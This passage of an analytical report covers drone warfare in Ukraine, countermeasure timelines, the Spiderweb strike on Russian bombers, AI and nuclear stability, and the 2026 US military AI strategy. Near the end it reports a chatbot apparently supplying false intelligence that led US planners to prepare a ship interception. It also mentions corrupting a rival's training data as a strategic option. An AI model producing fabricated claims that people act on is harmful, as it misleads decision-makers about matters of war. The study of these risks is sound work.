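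Losing Starlink also gave Russia a reason to reduce human control over its long-range drones. Without a link to the pilot, Russia can send a drone to a fixed point or let onboard software look for a target. Jamming gave both armies the same reason to automate drones at the front.

### How much drones did by themselves in 2026

Neither army routinely used fully autonomous weapons by late 2026. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that both countries have used drones that recognize targets, navigate and guide themselves with AI, but that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield. McAuliffe thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them is plausible within a few years. Zagorodnyuk judged in April that such weapons were still immature and often disappointing in combat.

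The Russian V2U is one of the most autonomous drones reported in use. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said it could search for and select targets by itself. This goes further than machine-vision guidance, where a person picks the target first. The claim comes from Russia's enemy and, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya, describes what the drone can do, so it does not prove that Russia has let the drone select targets by itself.

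Drones that work in groups have advanced more slowly than readers might expect from the word "swarm". Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukrainian units usually send three to eight drones together against one local objective. They found that current communications and reliability favour small teams of people and machines over autonomous swarms. Kazocins describes groups in which some drones act as decoys while others watch or attack. Coordinating such a group may require advanced software, but a person can still approve each strike.

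Attacks without soldiers present can also look more autonomous than they are, because people may still be making the decisions remotely. In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken a Russian position using only ground robots and drones, without Ukrainian casualties. He also said ground robots had completed more than 22,000 front-line missions in three months. Le Gleut and colleagues describe the 25,000 ground robots that Ukraine planned to buy in the first half of the year as remotely operated, and say that ground robots mainly carry supplies.

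But the pressure for more autonomy is growing. Le Gleut and colleagues describe a strip about 20 kilometres wide along the front where the enemy can quickly attack anything that moves, and where jamming is almost complete. Machines can work there only if they don't need a reliable radio or satellite signal. A fibre-optic cable solves this for some drones, but it is less practical for a robot driving through rubble or a drone flying hundreds of kilometres.

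### Published countermeasure times

According to the most quoted estimate, opposing forces in Ukraine take an average of six weeks to develop a countermeasure to new technology. The Canadian Press reported this figure in October 2026 and credited a French parliamentary committee. Le Gleut and colleagues, who wrote the committee's report, attribute it to the French armed forces staff. General Le Bouil had given the same average in November 2025. All three sources probably repeat one French military estimate, and none specifies which weapons it covers or how it was calculated.

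The Senate report also defines its six-week average in two ways. The summary gives it as the time from a new technology to the enemy's answer, while the main text gives it as the time from an innovation to either its spread or a countermeasure. Those are very different events, since spread helps the inventor and a countermeasure helps the enemy.

Other published figures measure different things. EGE's *Analyse des BITD émergentes et concurrentes de la France à l’export*, a study from a French school of economic intelligence, gives six weeks for the whole path from design to deployment. The French defence site Theatrum Belli, summarizing a European Parliament report, says Ukraine's innovation cycles last three to six months.

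| Period | What it describes | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | New drone technology to the enemy's answer | General Le Bouil, in Assemblée nationale |
| About 6 weeks | Innovation to its spread or a countermeasure | French armed forces staff, in Le Gleut and colleagues |
| 6 to 8 weeks | How long software and communications may keep working | Kazocins's judgement, in The Canadian Press |
| 6 weeks | Design to deployment in Ukraine | EGE |
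| About 8 weeks | Time between equipment upgrades | Experts at an electronic-warfare conference in Ukraine |
| 3 to 6 months | Ukraine's innovation cycles | European Parliament report, in Theatrum Belli |

Claims that cycles take hours or days are even weaker. Zagorodnyuk writes that innovation cycles sometimes last only days, but gives no example. A crew can change a setting in an afternoon, and Russia could have raised the altitude of its Shaheds overnight. But these changes show only how fast one side can act, which is one part of countermeasure time.

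In cases with known dates, adaptation often took much longer than six weeks. Excalibur shells had lost most of their accuracy to Russian jamming by August 2023, more than a year after the first deliveries. Russia's use of Starlink on long-range drones was restricted about 16 months after it was first reported. Fibre-optic drones still had no electronic countermeasure in 2026, about two years after they appeared.

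An average can also leave out the most important cases. If an analyst counts only the innovations that the enemy has already countered, the sample excludes those that still work, and the average is too short. Six weeks is a reasonable rough figure for a new frequency or a software change, but a poor guide to a change like the fibre-optic cable.

### Honcharuk's contest over time

In *Winning Time*, Honcharuk (2026), a former Ukrainian prime minister, argues that how fast each side adapts matters more than where they fight. He calls the contest the "Time Domain", by analogy with land, sea and air, and defines it as a competition over what amounts to countermeasure time. He would judge any decision a commander, engineer or purchasing official makes by how much of that time it gains.

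In late 2023, most of the senior officers Honcharuk knew opposed a separate service for drones, because each existing service had its own environment and drones operated in all of them. Ukraine created the Unmanned Systems Forces anyway. Honcharuk reports that the new service has about 2.5 percent of Ukraine's military personnel and caused about a third of Russian losses in the past year.

Those figures suggest a very productive force, but they don't show how much of its success comes from speed. Ukraine uses the drones alongside infantry, mines and artillery, which force Russian soldiers to slow down or come into the open. The Unmanned Systems Forces may also receive better pilots and more equipment than other units. Honcharuk advised their first commander and built the team that created one of their brigades, so he has first-hand knowledge but also a stake in the argument.

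He grants that a unit that updates every six weeks does not cancel the firepower of one that updates once a year, and that "a slower side can still pay in mass, as Russia does". In his account, mass determines how long a side can keep taking losses, and speed determines how much it gains for them. A faster army can therefore win most of the exchanges and still lose the war if it runs out of people first.

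His measure also treats all time as equally valuable. A month in which the enemy cannot jam a new scout drone may save some lives along one stretch of front, but a week in which it cannot stop an attack on its air defences might decide a campaign. Commanders would have to weigh what they could do with the time as well as how much they had.

### A toy calculation of unanswered advantage

A simple model shows how much time a fast side might win. Suppose an army fields a new version every R weeks and the enemy needs C weeks to answer each one. The army then holds an unanswered advantage for this share of the time:

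C / R, up to a maximum of 1

If C, the time the enemy takes to counter a new version, is six weeks, an army that fields a new version every 52 weeks has an unanswered advantage 12 percent of the time. The share rises to 50 percent with a new version every 12 weeks. It reaches 100 percent with one every six weeks, because each version arrives just as the enemy counters the last.

This assumes that every unit gets the new version on the first day. If it takes four weeks to equip them, and the enemy starts work on an answer as soon as the first unit uses it, only two of the six weeks remain in which the whole army benefits. The share falls from 100 percent to 33 percent. In general, with a delivery time of F weeks, it is:

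(C − F) / R, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

An army may therefore gain more from faster delivery than from faster design. Doubling the pace of invention to one version every three weeks raises the share from 33 to 67 percent. Keeping the six-week pace but cutting delivery from four weeks to one raises it from 33 to 83 percent. This is why it matters that Ukrainian improvements spread unevenly, and why Russia can gain a lot from an idea that it adopts late but supplies to everyone.

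An army could also keep a new weapon secret until every unit has it. It would then benefit from the full six weeks, but it would miss the early combat trials that reveal faults, and the enemy could still learn of the weapon beforehand through a spy or a captured sample. Software suits this approach better than hardware because an army can store an update and release it to many units at once.

The model does not account for the size of the advantage, so a version that raises the hit rate from 40 to 42 percent counts as much as one that makes jamming useless. It also assumes that the enemy always needs the same time to respond, although practice may make the enemy faster and a very new idea may take years to counter. Frequent changes can also introduce faults and confuse operators.

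Most importantly, the enemy is also innovating. If both armies field a new version every six weeks and both need six weeks to respond, the model gives each an unanswered advantage 100 percent of the time, even though the front may not move at all.

How much adaptation speed matters also depends on how many soldiers each side can recruit. Suppose, in another invented example, that an attacking army recruits 35,000 soldiers a month. It loses 30,000 in a month when it can counter the defender's latest drones and 42,000 in a month when it can't. If it lacks a counter 33 percent of the time, it loses about 34,000 a month on average and can carry on. At 50 percent, it loses 36,000 and starts to shrink.

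In this example, the defender's speed has little visible effect until it passes about 42 percent, after which the attacker can no longer replace its losses. The real figures may be close to such a threshold. An estimated 35,000 Russians were killed or wounded each month in 2025, and Russia recruited at least 33,000 people a month in 2024, although many of the wounded return to duty.

Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that Ukraine's Defence Minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, put Russian losses in the Donetsk region at 156 soldiers for each square kilometre gained. He wanted to raise the figure above 200, which he thought would make further Russian advances impossible. Russia could respond by recruiting more soldiers or finding a way to advance with fewer losses, so any such threshold can move.

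### Whether the changes cancelled out

Uncrewed boats clearly changed the balance at sea. Ukraine had almost no navy left by March 2022, and made its first publicly reported attack with uncrewed boats that October. Kasapoğlu estimates that by 2026 Ukraine had destroyed or damaged roughly 30 percent of the naval forces centred on Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Russia moved part of the fleet to more distant ports, and Ukraine secured its export routes. Kostiuk and colleagues add that Ukraine does not dominate the sea.

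This advantage lasted for years, probably because Russia could not adapt its ships as quickly as Ukraine adapted its boats. An army can replace a drone in days and split an infantry company into small groups, but a navy needs years to build a warship. Turkey had also closed the straits to warships from both countries, so Russia couldn't bring in replacements from its other fleets. Rapid redesign seems to achieve the most against an enemy whose equipment is expensive and slow to change.

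On land, the two sides' changes offset each other much more. Russia's fibre-optic drones helped it in Kursk, and Ukraine then built many of its own. The Starlink restriction helped Ukraine retake some ground, but Russia kept fighting with poorer communications. Interceptors made Shaheds cheaper to stop, and Russia launched more Shaheds. None of these changes led to a breakthrough.

Some analysts see a larger shift in Ukraine's favour. The Council on Foreign Relations credits Ukraine's drone innovation with reversing Russia's momentum. Ukraine's long-range attacks partly support this view. In June 2026 Ukrainian drones hit refineries in and around Moscow, and Kasapoğlu describes a severe fuel crisis in occupied Crimea after repeated attacks. But Russia was attacking Ukrainian cities on a record scale in the same months, so each side was doing more damage far behind the front.

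Even where the two sides' changes cancelled out, they could still have decided whether Ukraine survived. Livingstone reports that many Ukrainian front-line units had only 50 to 60 percent of their intended strength, and that in some sectors no more than 12 soldiers held 5 to 10 kilometres of front. An army that thin would probably have lost much more ground without drones. Honcharuk likewise calls innovation speed "a condition of existence" for Ukraine.

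Zagorodnyuk thinks the current mix of surveillance, cheap precision weapons and rapid adaptation favours defence, at least for now. This is another reason a quick conquest looks harder.

The start of a new war could be different, because both armies in Ukraine have had years to study each other, while an army at peace may own thousands of drones that the enemy has already learned to defeat. Kazocins warns NATO countries against stockpiling Ukraine's best drones in case Russia attacks. An attacker could also save several new weapons for the first day and use them all before the defender had learned to counter any of them. This advantage would matter most to a government that expected to win within weeks.

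## 2025 and 2026: new conventional weapons and the safety of nuclear forces

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 small first-person-view (FPV) drones at Russian bases for long-range bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. The SBU had smuggled the drones into Russia inside trucks, a method it had saved for that day. The attack showed that the danger FPV drones pose to nuclear forces depends on where they are launched. That danger had seemed small because the drones normally fly only a few tens of kilometres.

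### What the AI did

CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that operators outside Russia used Russian mobile-phone networks to fly the drones, which cost $600 to $1,000 each. One of the bases, Belaya, is in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The drones hit aircraft at four bases. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that a strike on a fifth, Ukrainka, failed because munitions exploded on the way there.

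Accounts differ on how the drones used AI. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* describes a mix of AI and manual control. It says that some drones lost their signal and used AI to follow a preplanned route, and that the warhead detonated automatically at the target. CSIS thinks AI probably helped the operators fly and aim, but found no public confirmation that any drone attacked autonomously. A second CSIS commentary, *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, states that the drones located and struck targets independently.

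The cautious version is more convincing because the SBU had good reason to advertise its technology but claimed only route-following and automatic detonation. If that is right, people chose the targets before launch, and the AI was a backup in case the link was lost, much like machine-vision guidance at the front.

The operation also took more than 18 months to plan, so it was not the product of a six-week adaptation cycle. Ukraine got cheap drones and experienced pilots from its fast cycle, but it achieved surprise through slow intelligence work.

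### How many aircraft Russia lost

The SBU said it had hit 41 aircraft. US officials estimated that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed around 10, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). Justin Bronk of RUSI counted 12 destroyed bombers in the available images, eight of them Tu-95s and four Tu-22s (Reuters' *How Ukraine pulled off an audacious attack deep inside Russia* (2025)). *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists seven Tu-95s as destroyed and one more as reportedly damaged. Ukraine also claimed hits on the Tu-160, Russia's other heavy bomber, but the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* found no evidence that the attack had destroyed any.

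Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the aircraft were only damaged and that Russia would restore them, Reuters reported. Satellite images of destroyed bombers make this hard to believe. Russia has not built a new Tu-95 since 1992.

The percentages vary even more than the counts because they are shares of different totals. Ukraine claimed to have hit 34 percent of Russia's cruise-missile carriers. A German general estimated that the attack damaged about 10 percent of the strategic bomber fleet (Arab News, *Ukrainian attack damaged 10% of Russia’s strategic bombers, Germany says*, 2025).

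The Tu-95 losses matter most for nuclear retaliation, since the Tu-22 is not one of Russia's heavy nuclear bombers. CSIS estimates that Russia had about 65 heavy bombers with a nuclear role before the attack, so losing seven Tu-95s removed about 11 percent of them. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 200 of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, also about 11 percent, are at bomber bases. Multiplying the two shares puts the loss at a little over 1 percent of the deployed force. This is an overestimate, because Ukraine destroyed aircraft rather than warheads, and other bombers could carry the same weapons.

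### Why Russia did not respond with nuclear threats

Russian officials were slow to comment. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (Kritik Bakis, 2026), an essay reprinted from *Foreign Affairs*, reports that President Putin told President Trump that Russia would respond, and that Russia then launched about 400 drones and 40 missiles at Kyiv. CSIS saw no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture.

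Yet Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine allows for nuclear use after attacks on critical military infrastructure whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". CSIS thought Ukraine's drone attack met this condition. That is debatable, since Russia could still retaliate with nearly all its nuclear forces. Starchak (2025) judged in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* that the losses were not critical for a retaliatory strike.

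The type of target helps explain the restraint. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* argues that Russia probably never expected its bombers to survive a full nuclear war, because they sit in the open at a few bases and take hours to reach their targets. Russia relies on submarines and road-mobile missiles to retaliate. Starchak adds that Russia had used the bombers for years to fire conventional missiles, first in Syria and then in Ukraine, which made them a realistic target for Kyiv.

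The attacker's identity probably mattered too. Russia reacted mildly when Ukraine destroyed Tu-22s with its own drones in 2023. It reacted more sharply when it saw Western help. In November 2024, after Ukraine used Western missiles against targets in Russia, Russia fired a nuclear-capable missile at Ukraine. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons. If a nuclear-armed rival had burned the same seven bombers, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether nuclear missiles were about to follow.

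The Atlantic Council concluded from the attack that analysts exaggerate the risk of nuclear escalation over conventional attacks. The case supports this for bombers that a non-nuclear state attacks during a long war, but it provides little evidence about other nuclear forces. Missile Matters predicts that Russia would treat the destruction of a missile submarine in dock as far more serious than the attack on bombers, and Starchak warns that submarines in port and missile systems could be the next targets.

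According to the essay that Kritik Bakis reprinted, unfulfilled threats either weaken deterrence or put a government under unbearable pressure to carry them out. A Russian leader who wanted to restore the doctrine's credibility might therefore respond more harshly next time, even to a smaller loss.

### Slow answers at the bases

Russia had plenty of warning. Ukrainian drones damaged bombers at Engels, one of its main bases, in 2022, and Russian officers began to discuss building shelters. According to Starchak, they delayed construction because they assumed nobody would dare attack part of the nuclear force, and because hangars would slow the aircraft down. A few days before Spiderweb, officials showed the defence minister a model of a half-open fabric hangar that would not have stopped a drone.

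Moving the aircraft was also difficult, because only four of Russia's roughly one hundred military airfields were suitable as permanent bases for its heavy bombers. Russia had no quick way to adapt, as with its warships in the Black Sea.

Kristensen and colleagues found from satellite images that since the attack Russia has moved most of its Tu-95s to Ukrainka, in the far east, and scattered its Tu-160s. Ukrainian long-range drones still hit two more Tu-95s at Engels in July and August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Knocks Out Two of Russia’s Irreplaceable Tu-95 Strategic Bombers*. The missile attacks on Ukraine also continued after the move. A Ukrainian air force spokesman quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run* said the bombers can fly back to European Russia within half a day.

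The attack could also affect arms-race stability. Starchak warned that Russia might replace its lost bombers with other nuclear weapons while nobody was verifying its arsenal. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent, although loading the extra warheads would take months on submarines and years on land-based missiles. So far Russia has said it will keep to the treaty's limits.

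Other nuclear powers took notice of the attack. DroneXL (2026) reported that an official at US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, called it "utterly eye-opening" in August 2026. Chinese strategists had debated for years whether drones could threaten nuclear forces, and the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Imposing Costs in the Indo-Pacific* says Spiderweb probably confirmed their fears. Better defences around bases would improve stability, because they would make a surprise attack less rewarding without threatening other countries' missiles.

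### India and Pakistan, May 2025

Three weeks before Spiderweb, India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, had used drones against each other. On 7 May 2025 India attacked targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. Over the next four days both countries attacked across the border with drones, missiles and artillery. India's drones included loitering weapons made in India, according to the aviation site BoltFlight. The fighting stopped on 10 May.

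According to the essay reprinted by Kritik Bakis, it was the two countries' most serious conventional conflict since 1999, and fear of nuclear escalation brought in outside powers quickly. The United States helped arrange the ceasefire, and China claims to have helped too. This fits the stability-instability paradox fairly well, since nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting but probably helped keep it short.

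The drones' effect is harder to judge because the two countries used them alongside aircraft and missiles, and nobody can separate the effects of each. Drones carry no pilots, which may have made losses easier to ignore but attacks more tempting. India's missiles also came closer to Pakistan's nuclear forces than drones did, striking an air base in Rawalpindi near the headquarters that manages those forces.

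Four days were also too short for either army to study the other's drones, redesign its own and send the new version into battle. The case shows that two nuclear-armed states once used drones against each other without a nuclear war, but it provides no evidence of how months of rapid redesign would affect two such rivals.

### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

Bombers parked on a runway are visible in satellite photographs. Mobile missiles and submarines are much harder to find, so second-strike capability depends on them. Software that could locate those missiles and submarines matters more for nuclear stability than a weapon that destroys a few bombers.

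RAND held workshops on this problem in 2017. Its report, described by Government Executive (2018), warned that AI might undermine crisis stability even if it only modestly improved a country's ability to combine data about enemy missiles. China, Russia and North Korea all use mobile launchers. If their leaders thought a rival could track these launchers, they would have a reason to fire early in a crisis.

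Horowitz explains how such tracking might work. On land, drones could watch an area for long periods while software combined their images with other intelligence almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines. Software could then help decide where to search next. Accurate conventional weapons would add to the danger, because an attacker might hope to destroy some launchers without using nuclear weapons.

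He also gives several replies. After finding a launcher, an attacker must still send its location to a weapon, and the launcher can keep moving until the weapon arrives. If a launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour and the strike arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within 15 kilometres of that sighting, an area of about 700 square kilometres. If the delay falls to 10 minutes, the area shrinks to about 80 square kilometres. In this simple example, which ignores roads and terrain, cutting the delay to a third cuts the search area to a ninth. An attacker could avoid the problem by tracking the launcher until impact, but would then need sensors and radio links that kept working while the defender tried to disrupt them.

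The attacker must also hit many launchers at the same time, or the survivors can fire. If it has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the chances are independent, its chance of destroying all 50 is about 8 percent. Even at 99 percent for each launcher, the chance of destroying all 50 is about 60 percent.

Kristensen and colleagues list 13 Russian missile submarines with 16 missiles each. At four warheads per missile, a single surviving submarine could carry 64 warheads. Horowitz doubts that underwater drones will make the oceans transparent, because small vehicles have little room for batteries and sensors, and data is hard to send through water. Watching even the known passages would take very many sensors, and better AI alone would not solve these problems.

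These replies give strong reasons to doubt that AI will soon make a first strike safe for the attacker, but weaker reasons for a government not to fear one. A government protecting its missiles may plan for the worst case because it cannot inspect the software its rival uses to search for them. Software can also improve much faster than a nuclear force. Russia has taken an average of eight years to build each of its newest missile submarines, while a rival could install better detection software in a few weeks. The defender can also respond quickly, for example with decoys and new patrol routes, but may not know that it needs to.

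The replies also depend on how fast technology advances, as Horowitz acknowledges. To show how much experts disagree, he cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected AI to be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years. AI was already making mathematical discoveries by 2026, so expert forecasts are a poor guide to how long the software will remain inadequate. This evidence does not apply to the limits on batteries and underwater communication, though AI may help engineers reduce those too.

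Fast conventional weapons could create a similar fear even if they can't find any missile launchers. If leaders expect to lose a conventional war within hours, they may prepare to fire nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, or let local commanders decide whether to fire. But Horowitz points out that recognizing missile launches faster could give leaders more time to think. How well they use that time would depend partly on how much they trust the system that recognizes the launches.

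### Three stages of trust

Horowitz based his 2026 model on the difference between how effective people believe a system is and how effective it really is. He expects the risk to stability to change from one of the model's three stages to the next.

In the first stage, people overrate a new system, which encourages automation bias. One of his examples is from 2003, when American forces shot down friendly aircraft because they placed too much trust in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe. He thinks the danger to strategic stability is greatest at this stage. An army might trust an algorithm to detect missile launches even though its designers had trained it mostly on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones. Leaders might also take more risks in a crisis because they believed AI had located the enemy's weapons.

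In the second stage, the trust gap, people trust the system less than they should because its early failures disappointed them, even though it keeps improving. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well. In nuclear warning, officers who trust a system too little could ignore it when it has correctly identified a false alarm.

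The third stage is calibration, when people have learned from experience what the system can do. They know roughly when to rely on it and when to check it, so both kinds of error become less likely.

The stages do not always follow this order. Some technologies improve so steadily that nobody becomes overexcited about them, and training can reduce automation bias even in the first stage. A serious accident can turn an organisation against a technology it had begun to use well. Horowitz adds that a little too much distrust may be useful in nuclear warning, because it protects against automation bias.

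The model organises possibilities, and its curve is not based on measurements. But it does explain how warnings about AI can be right at one time and exaggerated at another. It also implies that the worst case is a system good enough for people to want but not reliable enough to depend on.

Horowitz argues that states that are sure of their second-strike capability take fewer risks with AI. They can wait for better information, so they gain little from a faster but less reliable system. A state that fears losing its missiles in the first minutes of a war may accept the risk of error in return for speed. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than the United States, which has promised to keep a person involved in decisions about nuclear use.

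Russia seems to fit the claim about second-strike confidence, since it has shown interest in uncrewed, nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. Horowitz connects this interest with Russia's conventional military weakness against the United States. But he also expects authoritarian governments to like automation because they distrust their own officers, and Russia's government is authoritarian. One country's example is not enough to tell which reason matters more, and Horowitz leaves the claim about second-strike confidence for future evidence to settle.

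If he is right, better surveillance could harm the state that develops it. Suppose one country learns to track some of its rival's launchers. The rival becomes less sure it could retaliate after a first strike, so it automates more of its warning and launch systems to save time. The first country then faces an opponent more likely to fire by mistake.

### Can users learn to trust a system that keeps changing?

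Calibration takes time and experience with a particular system. If developers change the system every few weeks, users may have to start learning again before they have finished. Horowitz does not discuss this, and it remains an open question whether users can become calibrated under these conditions.

An officer who sees few mistakes between software updates could still find it difficult to tell how reliable the installed version is. Suppose the officer sees 20 alerts before the next update. One version of the software is right 95 percent of the time and another 90 percent, so the second makes twice as many mistakes. The officer would see no more than one mistake in about 74 percent of such periods with the better version, and in about 39 percent with the worse one.

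Much depends on how quickly people discover software errors. A drone pilot sees within minutes whether the guidance worked and may fly again the same day, but an officer watching for nuclear attack may serve a whole career without seeing a real one. If an update changes how the warning software handles rare signals, ordinary shifts will hardly ever reveal the change.

Developers could help by testing each version on the same set of cases and telling users what changed. Users might also learn to judge the series of updates as a whole, for instance by checking more carefully in the first days after each one. Neither step guarantees calibration, because new weapons and decoys also change the conditions in which the software works.

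Nuclear command systems normally change far more slowly than front-line drones, so this problem may appear first in the conventional systems around them. A base that defends its bombers or missiles against small drones will need to update those defenses often to keep up with new drone designs. An error in an update could lead officers to mistake a few stray drones for a planned attack on the nuclear force.

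### A large lead in AI

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could be more dangerous than any particular weapon or sensor, because the leading country could build many new military systems at once. Disarming a rival would require it to do several difficult things together: prevent a launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and missile silos, and shoot down any missiles that survived. The leading country's leaders would also have to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

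Pimpale thinks cost, more than physics, has kept this out of reach. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do much of the research and design work and cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The leader could then afford large numbers of radar satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads and kill fewer people, which might weaken the taboo.

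His central measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender can ruin itself by trying to stop every missile. In his example, AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, which makes missile defence cheaper than attack.

That example needs a hundredfold saving. A tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Pimpale's evidence on costs also falls short of a tenfold saving. At two American rocket companies, research and development account for 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration for 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, 31 to 51 percent of the cost would remain. Pimpale argues that production would become cheaper too, because most of the price of many components covers their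 design and testing. This is possible, but a tenfold saving would also require very large reductions in factory costs.

The best reply is that deterrence can survive even when one country is much weaker. The attacker must succeed almost completely on its first attempt, with a plan it could never rehearse against the real enemy. If 100 Russian warheads survived the first strike and the attacker's defences stopped 90 percent of them, ten would still get through, and few leaders would accept the loss of ten cities. The defender would also see thousands of satellites and interceptors being launched over several years, and could add missiles and decoys in that time. Pimpale agrees that building more weapons would work at first, but thinks the weaker country would eventually run out of money.

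Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, also think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence (80000_Hours (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*). But they say a state that did escape deterrence could be "unrivalled" in its ability to threaten others.

Present evidence favors the reply over the argument, at least on whether anyone could carry out a safe first strike. The argument is more convincing as an account of what a weaker country might fear. A country with a large and growing lead in AI might keep producing new weapons before its rival had countered the previous ones. Its advantage would then last, contrary to what Huntington expected, and could give the rival a motive for preventive war.

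Pimpale lists what the weaker country could do before the gap became too wide. It could interfere with the leader's supply of chips, corrupt its training data or sabotage its training runs. Physical attacks on data centres would be the most dangerous choice and would probably start a war. A treaty could limit interceptors or satellites, but the leader would have little reason to sign one.

This can happen even if the feared weapons don't work or don't exist. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn of an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with very broad abilities, in which states expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend making a country's AI industry more resilient, drawing on measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. A government that expects its AI industry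 and nuclear forces to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack to prevent it.

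## 2026: fast iteration becomes policy in the United States and China

Ukraine and Russia learned to redesign weapons within weeks because they were fighting for every stretch of front. On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the American armed forces to work at a similar pace without waiting for a war with a major power. His AI strategy (2026) for the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". China's leaders had called for AI-enabled forces years earlier, but their published plans set fewer short deadlines.

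### What the strategy orders

Hegseth created seven "pace-setting projects". Each has a single leader, who must report progress monthly and show first results to users within six months (by early July 2026). Three of the projects speed up parts of the adaptation cycle.

Swarm Forge brings elite combat units and technology companies together to find new ways of fighting with AI-enabled weapons and against them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) describes the terms the department sent to companies. At quarterly field trials called Crucibles, each swarm must have at least four drones in the air at once. Officials want the swarm to complete a whole mission by itself, such as finding and attacking a target, and to keep working under jamming. The end product is a package of drones, software and tactics ready to move to operational units in 90 days or less.

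The terms also call for software that learns in the field and can adjust its confidence thresholds during a mission. Such a threshold is the minimum confidence score at which the software labels an object as, say, a tank. If the threshold dropped from 90 to 70 percent mid-flight, the drone would accept identifications it had rejected during testing. Officials wrote that a swarm should need "minimal operator intervention" and remain under "meaningful human command", leaving companies to work out how to meet both requirements.

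In Ender's Foundry, a simulation project, developers try a change in a simulated battle before they build it, then use results from the field to help correct the simulation. The AlphaDogfight program showed why this correction matters, since it came to favour head-on attacks in a simulator where collisions were not fatal.

The purpose of Open Arsenal, in Hegseth's words, is "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". The intel is technical, such as what analysts learn from a captured drone. Hours are plausible for a software change, such as programming a jammer to block a newly discovered frequency, but a new interceptor still has to be manufactured.

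In the earlier toy model, suppose an enemy fields a new version every 12 weeks, and the United States needs four weeks to design an answer and two to deliver it. The enemy then has an unanswered advantage half the time. If Open Arsenal cut the design work to one day, that share would fall to about 18 percent. Even instant design would only lower it to about 17 percent, because delivery would still take two weeks.

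Hegseth also wants troops to have the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" terms, which later led to a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The department's AI office must measure how fast each project deploys its products and completes an operational cycle. It must also measure how much people use each AI system and how much the system affects missions, and future funding will largely depend on these figures. Usage is easier to measure than the effect on missions, so a popular tool could do well even if its answers are poor.

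A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth's list of possible barriers includes testing and certification as well as contracting and hiring. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is departmental policy, so the board may be able to waive parts of it, although Hegseth does not mention the directive.

### The risk of waiting and the risk of error

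Hegseth justifies this pace by saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment. In AI research, it means getting a system to do what its developers and users intend, but he may partly mean agreement between offices. He does not estimate either risk.

Whether a flawed software update does more harm than a late one probably depends on what the software is used for. Updating quickly is sensible for interceptor drones. If an update makes them miss slightly more often, the crew loses some cheap drones and notices within days, whereas a month's delay lets more Shaheds through.

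In spring 2026, US military intelligence received a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship, according to four people who spoke to CNN and are quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). A chatbot had reportedly supplied the false information (Greenbaum, *How An AI Chatbot Seemingly 'Almost Started A War'*, 2026).

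The headlines probably overstate how close the two countries came to war. Campbell (2026), in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, describes a near-attack, but CNN's sources described an interception, and China might have responded only with a protest. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, still has good reason to treat the episode as a real danger between nuclear powers. The danger arose without an autonomous weapon, because the people who controlled the ships and aircraft were planning to use them based on false information generated by AI.

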